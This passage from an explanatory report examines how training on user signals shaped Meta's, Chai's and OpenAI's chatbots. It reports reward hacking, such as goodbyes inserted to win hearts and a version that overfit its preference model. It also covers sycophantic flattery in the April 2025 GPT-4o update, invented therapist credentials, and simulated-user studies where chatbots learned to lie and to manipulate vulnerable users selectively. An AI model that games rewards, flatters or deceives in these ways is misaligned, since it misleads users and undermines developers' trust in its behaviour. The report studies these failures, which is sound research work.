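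Helpfulness fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary, so the differences between scores are more informative. If the scores are on the usual log-odds scale, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer in about 56% of comparisons. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. Han and colleagues attribute the loss to a fixed optimisation budget, in which optimising for hearts leaves less for helpfulness and safety.

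The safety figures got slightly worse in both versions. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a correct one, so the heart model sometimes penalised valid refusals. Peng and colleagues had corrected their data for a similar problem. Meta's researchers tried filtering out such examples, but this helped only marginally. They left the examples in and relied on the safety reward, which only partly compensated.

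### How the chatbot learned to say goodbye

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Answer length barely changed. When a user expressed thanks, the baseline answer included a wish for a wonderful rest of the day, while an answer that the heart model scored higher included a wish for "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

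Training also produced a reward hack, which developed as follows:

1. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation on a friendly note.
2. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as the average message to have a heart.
3. The heart model learned to give high scores to farewells.
4. When one of the chatbot's four answers to a prompt contained a farewell, that answer had an advantage, and training made farewells more common.
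5. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one.

Comparing four answers to the same prompt should have reduced the bias towards situations where people give hearts easily, because the situation is the same for all four. But a chatbot can change the situation by saying goodbye, which makes an ordinary exchange look like the end of a conversation. In one of Meta's examples, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version said goodbye after each message.

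The extra farewells explain little of the increase in hearts. Even if every additional "bye" message were still twice as likely to get a heart, the rise in these messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase total hearts by only about 2%, compared with the measured 28%. Most of the gain must have come from other changes that are harder to count than the farewells, probably including the warmer tone.

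Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one did not repeat its goodbyes. But the moderate version still said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and both trained versions ended their answers with only about half as many follow-up questions. Cursor's Composer, by contrast, had drifted towards asking too many questions. For Meta AI, ending a message with a question kept the conversation open and made a heart less likely. Some of the lost questions were probably filler, such as asking how else the chatbot could help, but others would have helped a user who was unhappy or had not explained a problem fully. Meta had chosen the heart partly because hearts predicted that users would return, but training on them produced a chatbot that tended to close conversations.

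The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. This would still reward a farewell to someone who is leaving, but not a farewell in reply to a greeting. In the experiment, they limited the problem by trying several weights and favouring the moderate one. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a later study of Meta's character chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) concluded that models of user signals are unsuitable for direct optimisation in RL.

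### Warmth and accuracy

Users gave some of the hearts in Meta's data to factual answers they thought were correct. But the heart model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for improving tone and style. The live test counted hearts, so it cannot show whether users of the warmer versions were better or worse informed.

For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) at the University of Oxford rewrote chatbot answers in a warmer style, while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the results. One was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on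 average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Training on answers in a cold, concise style did not consistently increase errors, which suggests that the warmth, rather than the extra training, caused the increase.

Meta's method differed in ways that could make the effect smaller. It kept a helpfulness reward and a KL penalty throughout, and it rewarded warmth only to the extent that warmth attracted hearts. The Oxford figures therefore can't be used to estimate how many errors Meta's versions made. They do show that a change in tone can reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell most when users were sad, which is presumably common in the relationship support conversations where Meta's hearts increased most. Standard tests might not have revealed the problem, because the warm models, with one exception, did about as well as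 the originals on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics.

### One round of training

Meta's experiment covered one round of the training loop, ending with users' reactions to the new versions. Han and colleagues did not train another version on the new hearts, so their results can't show whether a second round would add another 28%, add little or lose some of the gain.

A second round of training might well have corrected the unwanted goodbyes. The new data would have contained many farewells to people who were not leaving, mostly without hearts, and a retrained heart model could have learned to tell them apart from welcome ones. But users did give more hearts to the versions with a cheerful tone, so retraining would probably have reinforced that tone, along with any loss of accuracy that users did not notice.

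## Meta's character chatbots and fifteen rounds of training for engagement

Meta's heart experiment stopped after one round. The company developed fifteen versions of its character chatbots, which play a persona such as a friend or a fictional hero, and published measurements for each. The goal was to increase engagement, meaning how many people use a product, how often and for how long. Chai Research, which makes a popular chatbot app, had published experiments with the same goal three years earlier.

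### Chai's experiments in 2023

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to make a chatbot more engaging without changing its weights. The chatbot was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that Chai had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. It wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a much smaller reward model picked the one to send.

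Chai trained the reward model on user behaviour. In one version, a reply counted as good if the user wrote again. In another, it counted as good if the user did not press the button that requests a different reply. A third required both. Chai gave each version to a separate group of new users and compared these groups over 30 days with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
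|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not request a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points. They are relative, so a 30% increase would raise retention from 10% to 13%. The signal that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least, which suggests that a long conversation is a weak sign of a satisfied user. Explicit ratings were even less useful. About 84% of rated messages had the maximum four stars, and a reward model trained to predict that rating had no clear effect on conversation length.

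Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. The abstract reports a largest gain of 70%, but the largest in the experiments described in the paper is about 54%, and the text still has placeholders where some results should be. Adding a one-second delay to replies shortened conversations by 3%, so conversation length depends on more than what the chatbot writes.

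In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used a similar method on logs from Meta's BlenderBot and analysed how the selected replies differed in content, which Irvine and colleagues did not. Selecting the replies most likely to get a response raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% and of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Crowdworkers liked these replies no better than the original chatbot's. Pang and colleagues suggest that this selection may have favoured replies that provoked people into answering. Selecting the replies most likely to get a joyful response of at least five words cut controversial replies to 8.5% and unfriendly ones to 6%, and crowdworkers preferred these replies to the original chatbot's.

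### One cycle of training

Meta's AI Studio let people create characters and share them on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. One early example in the announcement by Meta (2024) was a chef's character that gave travellers tips on local dining customs. Nie and colleagues call the process of improving the underlying model CharacterFlywheel. Meta tested versions 1 to 7 mainly inside the company before the public launch on 29 July 2024, and released versions 8 to 15 over the following eight months. One cycle ran as follows:

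1. Meta deploys a model and logs its conversations.
2. Software filters the logs for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and balances the rest. No character may supply more than 3% of the conversations, for example.
3. Trained annotators compare alternative replies and choose the more engaging one. They also mark unnecessary refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies.
4. Meta trains preference models on the annotators' choices. It trains separate models to predict user signals, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes.
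5. Several models write replies to recent prompts. The best-scoring reply to each prompt becomes a training example if its score is high enough, a method called rejection sampling.
6. Meta fine-tunes Llama 3.1, its 70-billion-parameter base model, on these and other examples. A short stage of direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model, then fixes urgent problems of safety and style.
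7. Meta runs RL with the preference scores as the main reward.
8. Meta tests the candidates offline and runs a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the current one.

The main reward therefore came from annotators. Users supplied the conversations and helped determine which replies became training examples, and their behaviour decided the A/B tests. The RL stage improved individual replies to a fixed conversation history, so only the A/B tests could measure whether people came back the next day.

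Fine-tuning began from Llama 3.1, but the training examples came from recent conversations, so a habit of one version could reach the next through the data. Small changes could therefore still build up, as they did in the earlier flattery example. The KL penalty in the RL stage also used a moving reference, an average of the initial and intermediate checkpoints, which falls somewhere between the fixed and the fully updated reference in that example.

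### Breadth and depth

Nie and colleagues measured engagement in two ways. For breadth, they took the share of test days on which each person was active and averaged it over everyone in the group, including people who never used the product. For depth, they averaged total use, such as the number of messages sent, over only those who used the product at least once.

Suppose a group has three users. In one week, Ana sends 70 messages and is active every day, Ben sends 8 messages on two days, and Carl sends none. Breadth is (7 + 2 + 0) / 21, or 43%, and depth is 78 / 2, or 39 messages. If the new model annoys Ben and he sends no messages, breadth falls to 33% but depth rises to 70 messages, although nobody has written more. Because depth can rise when light users leave, it is safest to read the two measures together.

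The table gives results for the versions Meta released after launch. The win rate is the share of user prompts on which the preference model scored the new version's reply above the old one's, so 50% means no difference.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate on user traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% |
| 9 (September) | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 (September) | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% |
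| 11 (October) | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% |
| 12 (November) | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% |
| 13 (January 2025) | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% |
| 14 (February) | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% |
| 15 (March) | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% |

By Nie and colleagues' own figures, six of the eight versions improved on the baseline in both breadth and depth, although they report that seven did. Seven versions improved in breadth and seven in depth, because version 8 lost a little breadth and version 12 lost depth. Both gains were statistically significant for four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14).

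If the gains from each round compounded, breadth would have grown by about 21% and depth by about 74% over the eight versions. This is a rough estimate, since seven-day gains may fade. Meta's chart also shows cumulative engagement rising, but Nie and colleagues caution that model updates do not explain all the growth.

Some of the gains in the A/B tests came from image generation rather than from training on conversations. Version 9 introduced image generation on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only model and accounts for almost all of that version's gain. In version 10, the chatbot also began to send images without being asked, which Nie and colleagues consider the main reason for that version's gain in breadth.

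### The value of fresh conversations

Meta also ran an A/B test to isolate the effect of using newer prompts. Starting from the same checkpoint, it trained one model with RL on prompts from conversations with the latest version and another on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The model trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more engagement breadth. This is rare evidence from a deployed product that a provider benefits from continually collecting new conversations.

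The preference models also went out of date quickly. A model trained on data up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices on 72.5% of comparisons from the September batch, but on only 57.2% from October. For comparisons that annotators made while chatting with a character themselves, its accuracy on later batches was 50% to 51%, about chance. Meta had kept the annotation guidelines largely constant, so most of the change probably came from the conversations and the replies being compared. Adding the new batch to the training data restored the accuracy but required another round of annotation.

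### The failure of version 12

Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on user traffic, at 70.7%. On conversations from internal testing, its win rate was only 43.7%, which means the preference model usually scored the previous version higher there. In the A/B test that followed, depth fell by 2.9%, the worst result of any version, and breadth did not change.

Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting the reward model, a form of reward hacking. They say RL had moved the policy towards kinds of replies that the preference model could not score reliably.

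After this failure, Meta set a ceiling of 65% on the win rate, with 60% as the ideal. The evidence for the 65% ceiling is weak. Version 11 had reached 66.5% and was one of the most successful versions. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the ceiling, but their appendix gives 68.1% for version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth. A second preference model, which compares two replies directly, put version 14 at 64%.

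Version 12 stands out more clearly by the gap between its two win rates, which was 27 points, compared with 11 for version 14, the next largest. Meta now also treats a large gap as a warning. That seems the better rule, though a single failure isn't enough to establish either rule.

### Why Meta kept user signals out of RL

In a small study, the models that predicted a thumbs-up or a continued conversation largely agreed with the annotators' preference model about which versions were better. Meta still decided against using these predictive models as a direct reward in RL because they had learned four biases from how people react.

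People often give a thumbs-up to a chatbot's concrete final answer but not to the clarifying questions that led to it. A model trained on these reactions scores long answers higher than useful questions. Training in the heart experiment similarly halved the number of follow-up questions.

People also tend to react as a conversation ends, which is why Meta AI learned to say goodbye. Nie and colleagues connect this bias with the flattery OpenAI later found in ChatGPT.

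The share of positive reactions differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. A signal model can therefore predict reactions fairly well from the kind of conversation alone, without measuring the quality of the reply. In RL, a chatbot could then learn to steer an ordinary chat towards a kind that gets more approval.

Finally, the signal models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed. Someone who has enjoyed the conversation so far may well approve of a mediocre reply.

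Meta instead used the two signals as additional scores when it ranked replies for rejection sampling. This limits their influence because the chatbot learns from a fixed set of selected replies and cannot keep searching for higher-scoring ones. The signals' biases can still affect which replies are selected.

### How emojis spread without a reward

Meta also found that habits can grow even when the reward model cannot detect them. During 120 steps of RL, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48.

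They attribute this to a language model's tendency to copy the style of the conversation so far. The training prompts were real conversations that already contained emojis, some of them written by earlier versions of the chatbot. Correcting only the reward would not fix this, so Meta began to clean the prompts as well. Similar cleaning cut overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" by 60% in live conversations.

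Another explanation fits the emoji result. If annotators liked cheerful wording, the reward model could score that wording higher, and emojis might increase because they usually accompany it. A run with emojis removed from the prompts as well would help distinguish the two explanations, but Nie and colleagues do not report one. Either way, hiding emojis from the reward model was not enough to stop them from spreading.

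### Drift in tone and the claim of self-correction

The share of replies with positive sentiment rose by 33%, from 47.3% in version 1 to 63% in version 8. Most of this increase came before the public could use the product, since version 7 had already reached 55.6%. Feedback from annotators and internal testers therefore explains more of the increase than public reactions do. The appendix has no sentiment figures after version 8, so it does not show whether the eight months of public use made replies even more positive.

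Several other changes were clearly useful. Replies that violated the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Unnecessary refusals in internal tests jumped to 29% in version 5, then fell to 14.6% by version 15. Nie and colleagues present such recoveries as evidence that the process corrects itself if developers monitor it closely.

Their other main example is less well supported. They describe a sharp rise in emojis in versions 11 and 12, which Meta reversed by changing the annotation guidelines and the data. But their appendix lists emojis in about 16% to 17% of those versions' replies, a lower share than in version 10, and has no figures for the versions after the correction. The description and the appendix figures may be based on different sets of prompts.

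The recoveries were also from faults that annoy users. As at Cursor, a fault that pleases them would be harder to catch, and it could also raise the engagement Meta was trying to increase.

### What the engagement tests left out

Meta's tests did not measure whether users came to believe false things, grew dependent on a character or felt better or worse over time. Meta also ran standard tests of knowledge, and version 14 scored 84.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, slightly above the base model's 83.6%. Those tests do not cover a character's claims about itself. 404 Media found that user-made therapist characters in AI Studio invented licence numbers and education when pressed for their credentials. Meta's measure of steerability could reward such inventions, because it counts a failure to maintain the character's traits as a violation.

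The best evidence on dependence comes from a trial with Llama 3.1 70B, the same base model Meta used. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the model's internal activations to make it more or less friendly and personal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to have short conversations with these versions every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, participants rated the versions that sought a relationship 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than those that avoided one. By the twentieth session, the lead was 4 points. At the reported rates of change, it would still have been above 9 points after the first week, the length of Meta's A/B tests.

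Participants grew more attached to the chatbots over time, even as they found them less appealing. Each week they became sadder about conversations ending, and this increase was larger with the relationship-seeking versions. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and the relationship-seeking versions produced roughly one additional such case for every 23 people. Using these versions for four weeks had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. Engagement and attachment were both highest at a moderate level of friendliness, so a company that tunes a chatbot for engagement could also end up maximizing attachment. The trial did not include Meta's versions, and it is unknown where they would fall on this scale.

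Other studies are less worrying or less conclusive. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 22% of participants kept using a companion chatbot after the study ended, compared with 62% of those assigned to word games. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use predicted lower wellbeing later, but the associations were very small and don't establish a cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the research on loneliness and dependence as divided, with results that vary by user, chatbot design and pattern of use.

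There is more direct evidence that the signals Meta relied on can rise along with harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Conversations tended to continue much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient. The sample includes only people who reported harm, and the pattern is a correlation, but such conversations would score well on a measure of conversation depth.

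Thumbs-up ratings have a similar weakness. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs or take over decisions that depend on their values. The most common severe problem, distorted belief, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs-up more often than average.

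In January 2026, Meta halted teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a version for them with parental controls. Fortune (2026) reported that the halt came days before a New Mexico trial over claims that Meta's platform had exposed children to sexual exploitation, and amid wider concern about AI and young people's mental health. The engagement results for CharacterFlywheel do not separate teenagers from adults.

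## ChatGPT and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta kept its models of user signals out of reinforcement learning, but OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. The update also included several other changes. OpenAI withdrew it within days because the chatbot had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI had posted a few days earlier.

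| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Weekend of 26–27 April | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model's behaviour fell short |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the problem quickly |
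| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its longer account |

### Several changes at once

OpenAI trains its updates on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like them. Staff test many small changes separately, combine them in one model and then evaluate that model. Among other things, the April update changed how OpenAI used feedback, how ChatGPT remembered earlier conversations and how recent its data was. The reward from thumbs ratings was one of the changes in the update.

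OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that the combination may have contributed to sycophancy. Together, the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory worsened the effects in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it increased sycophancy in general.

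Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. In an invented example, the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.4 points below a plain one, and three changes each narrow that gap by 0.15 points. With any one change, the flattering answer still scores 0.25 points lower, so separate tests look fine. With all three, it scores 0.05 points higher. Under the earlier formula for the KL penalty, with β at 0.05, training with one change would divide the odds of flattery by about 150, while training with all three would multiply them by 2.7.

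OpenAI's post doesn't include the actual reward weights or the result of a training run without the thumbs reward, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings. Meta's experiment varied only the weight of the heart reward, so it could isolate the effect of hearts. Simulations can isolate the effect of thumbs ratings in the same way.

OpenAI's two posts also differ in emphasis. In the first, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and says it already used thumbs ratings to teach its models. In the second, it describes the thumbs reward as an addition. Willison (2025), in a blog post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, after collecting them for years. The posts are compatible if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, such as to choose training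 examples.

### Why OpenAI released the update

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Sycophancy can harm well-meaning users, but the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious ones.

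OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. The test measured thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, so good ratings in the test were weak evidence of quality, as in Cursor's test of Composer.

The remaining check was hands-on use by internal experts, some of whom felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company weighed these impressions against positive test results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

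### The New York Times investigation

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation published in November 2025. They report that engineers made many versions of the April update and chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety to test on users. Four employees told them that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure inside the company. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company pays attention to it because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

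Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged the problem, unless the discussion stayed outside the formal review. In both accounts, favourable user data outweighed the testers' doubts.

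Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI staff traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. This explanation is closer to OpenAI's first post than to its second, which included other changes that OpenAI thought had contributed.

OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to a version from late March, called GG, which it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They say OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Undoing the latest round of training does not remove sycophancy introduced by earlier rounds.

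The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was withdrawn after less than a week of general use, but the reported conversations ran through the spring and summer, so it cannot account for most of the cases. Such cases also cannot show how often the chatbot caused a crisis or made one worse.

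### How people rate sycophantic answers

Chatbots were sycophantic before the April update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit users had judged the writer of a post about a personal conflict to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The tests used a GPT-4o version from November 2024, according to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

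The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants talked with a version of GPT-4o about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as justified for some participants and unjustified for others. Participants who talked to the affirming version rated its answers 9% higher in quality, and their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was 13% higher. If those ratings had served as a reward, training would have favoured affirming answers.

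But the comparison was with a chatbot that disapproved of the user, so part of the gap may reflect a dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, because people often took neutral answers as approval. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* also compares agreeable chatbots with disagreeable ones, in three experiments on political topics with 3,285 participants. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, whereas one-sided facts made participants' attitudes more extreme, so a thumbs-up for a conversation with both rewards the one-sided facts as well as the validation.

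In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot and choose one to continue with. People chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging version more often said it gave the most objective advice.

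Two studies that included an ordinary chatbot did not find that people preferred extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of several versions of GPT-5.4-mini, each with a different system prompt. Participants rated the version told to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the default. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the default, but with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences.

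*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) covers a much larger set of about 10,000 conversations with 1,510 people. Each participant made ten decisions, such as how to invest or share money, some of them after talking to a chatbot. Participants found the more sycophantic version of the chatbot slightly less useful than the baseline (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03 points). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this was only marginally significant. The differences are tiny, but they count against the idea that users always want more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as people like.

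Together, these experiments suggest that a company loses approval by making its chatbot more critical, but does not reliably gain approval by making it more flattering. Training on approval would then make existing sycophancy hard to remove, but give the company less reason to add more. The HH version may be an exception, since users preferred it to the alternatives, but it also differed from them in other ways. People may also want more validation in personal conversations than when making the financial choices in Conlon and Schwardmann's study.

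### What sycophantic answers do to people

In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, people who talked to the affirming version rated themselves 25% more in the right, a difference of about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In experiments with invented conflicts, the effects on ratings were about twice as large. Participants in those experiments also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 50% of those who had read an affirming answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one. Telling people that a human rather than an AI had written the answer did not change the effects on their judgement.

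These effects followed a single conversation, but Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, who either discussed personal topics with a chatbot every other day or were in a control group that used no chatbot. By the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral chatbot. The difference was small (0.2 standard deviations), and they spent no less time with other people. They felt that the chatbot understood them better as the three weeks went on, so a longer test would not necessarily have made it less popular.

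Sycophancy can also prevent people from noticing mistakes. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that, in an experiment on novices solving problems, a less sycophantic chatbot moved more of their wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people had to discover a hidden rule. Talking to a popular chatbot with its default behaviour made participants more confident but brought them no closer to the right answer.

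Conlon and Schwardmann compared chatbot users with people who decided alone and found a more favourable result. Before each decision, participants stated which way they were leaning. The baseline chatbot mostly raised arguments for that side, yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. It also made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% had expected the two sides to move apart. With the more sycophantic version, the convergence largely disappeared, but the two sides still did not move apart. On these tasks, extra sycophancy made the advice less useful, but no worse than having no advice. Cheng and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so their experiment cannot show whether the affirming version left people worse off than not using one.

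### The case for listening to users

OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Meta's BlenderBot study supports this, since its crowdworkers mostly agreed with users who marked messages as off topic. Praise is harder to interpret, partly because of the bias Meta found towards the ends of conversations.

Users also exposed the April problem faster than OpenAI's tests did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that complaints began right away. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, two days after the full release, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update.

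The A/B test may have missed this partly because users rate answers one at a time. A user can enjoy praise for a business idea until they discover that every idea gets the same praise. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who felt that ChatGPT's feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position. A test that averages reactions can also hide strong objections from a minority. People throughout the company can notice the problem when someone posts a single absurd example in public.

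More specific questions might produce better feedback than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as far more sycophantic than the others, by 2.3 standard deviations. People can evidently recognise the behaviour when asked about it. A company could ask a sample of users whether an answer was too agreeable and use the replies to check whether its thumbs ratings favour such answers.

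Complaints can also push a company back towards sycophancy. Some users in the *User Detection* study valued ChatGPT's validation, and one account credited it with improving a person's mental health. When OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users called it cold and felt they had lost a friend. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. By then, customers could choose a friendlier personality.

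### New launch rules and later measurements

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence against a model was qualitative. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early test phase for some updates. It also began listing known limitations in its release notes.

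OpenAI's first post said it would revise how it uses feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not promise to stop training on feedback. The value of the change depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction, since HH would have scored well if the measure had been how often people returned.

In its system card for GPT-5, a document about the model's safety and performance, OpenAI reported significant advances in minimising sycophancy. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for its reasoning version, where lower is better. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* shows that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users in early A/B tests of the main model. The A/B figures are more useful because they come from real conversations,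 which a fixed set of test prompts may not represent.

By September 2026, OpenAI also required its most capable models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). This requirement mainly addresses agents that might take harmful actions. In tests of conversations with users under 18, GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on emotional reliance, a problem closer to sycophancy.

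Comparisons across the industry show less progress. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models available in September 2026. Every model raised more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Neither this imbalance nor their measures of flattery and agreement showed a significant trend since 2024. OpenAI's improvement is compatible with this result because it was measured for one company's model, against a predecessor known for flattery.

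Naveed and Fain measured how much of the remaining sycophancy depends on instructions. On a benchmark of opinions about language research, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time by default and 54.8% when its system prompt put accuracy first. In another test, where a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers, the default version was accurate 59.6% of the time, the accuracy-first version 81.9%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. A company can therefore reduce sycophancy substantially without retraining the model, but in their experiment with real people, users found the accuracy-first version least satisfying.

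## Simulated users and manipulation aimed at a few

Almost six months before OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reported in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on user approval could produce behaviour far worse than flattery. The researchers simulated users with language models, so they could run many rounds of training without exposing real people to the results. The trained chatbots encouraged drug use and lied about bookings. When only a few users rewarded harmful advice, a chatbot learned to give it to those users and behave normally with everyone else.

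### The training loop in simulation

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Each round ran as follows:

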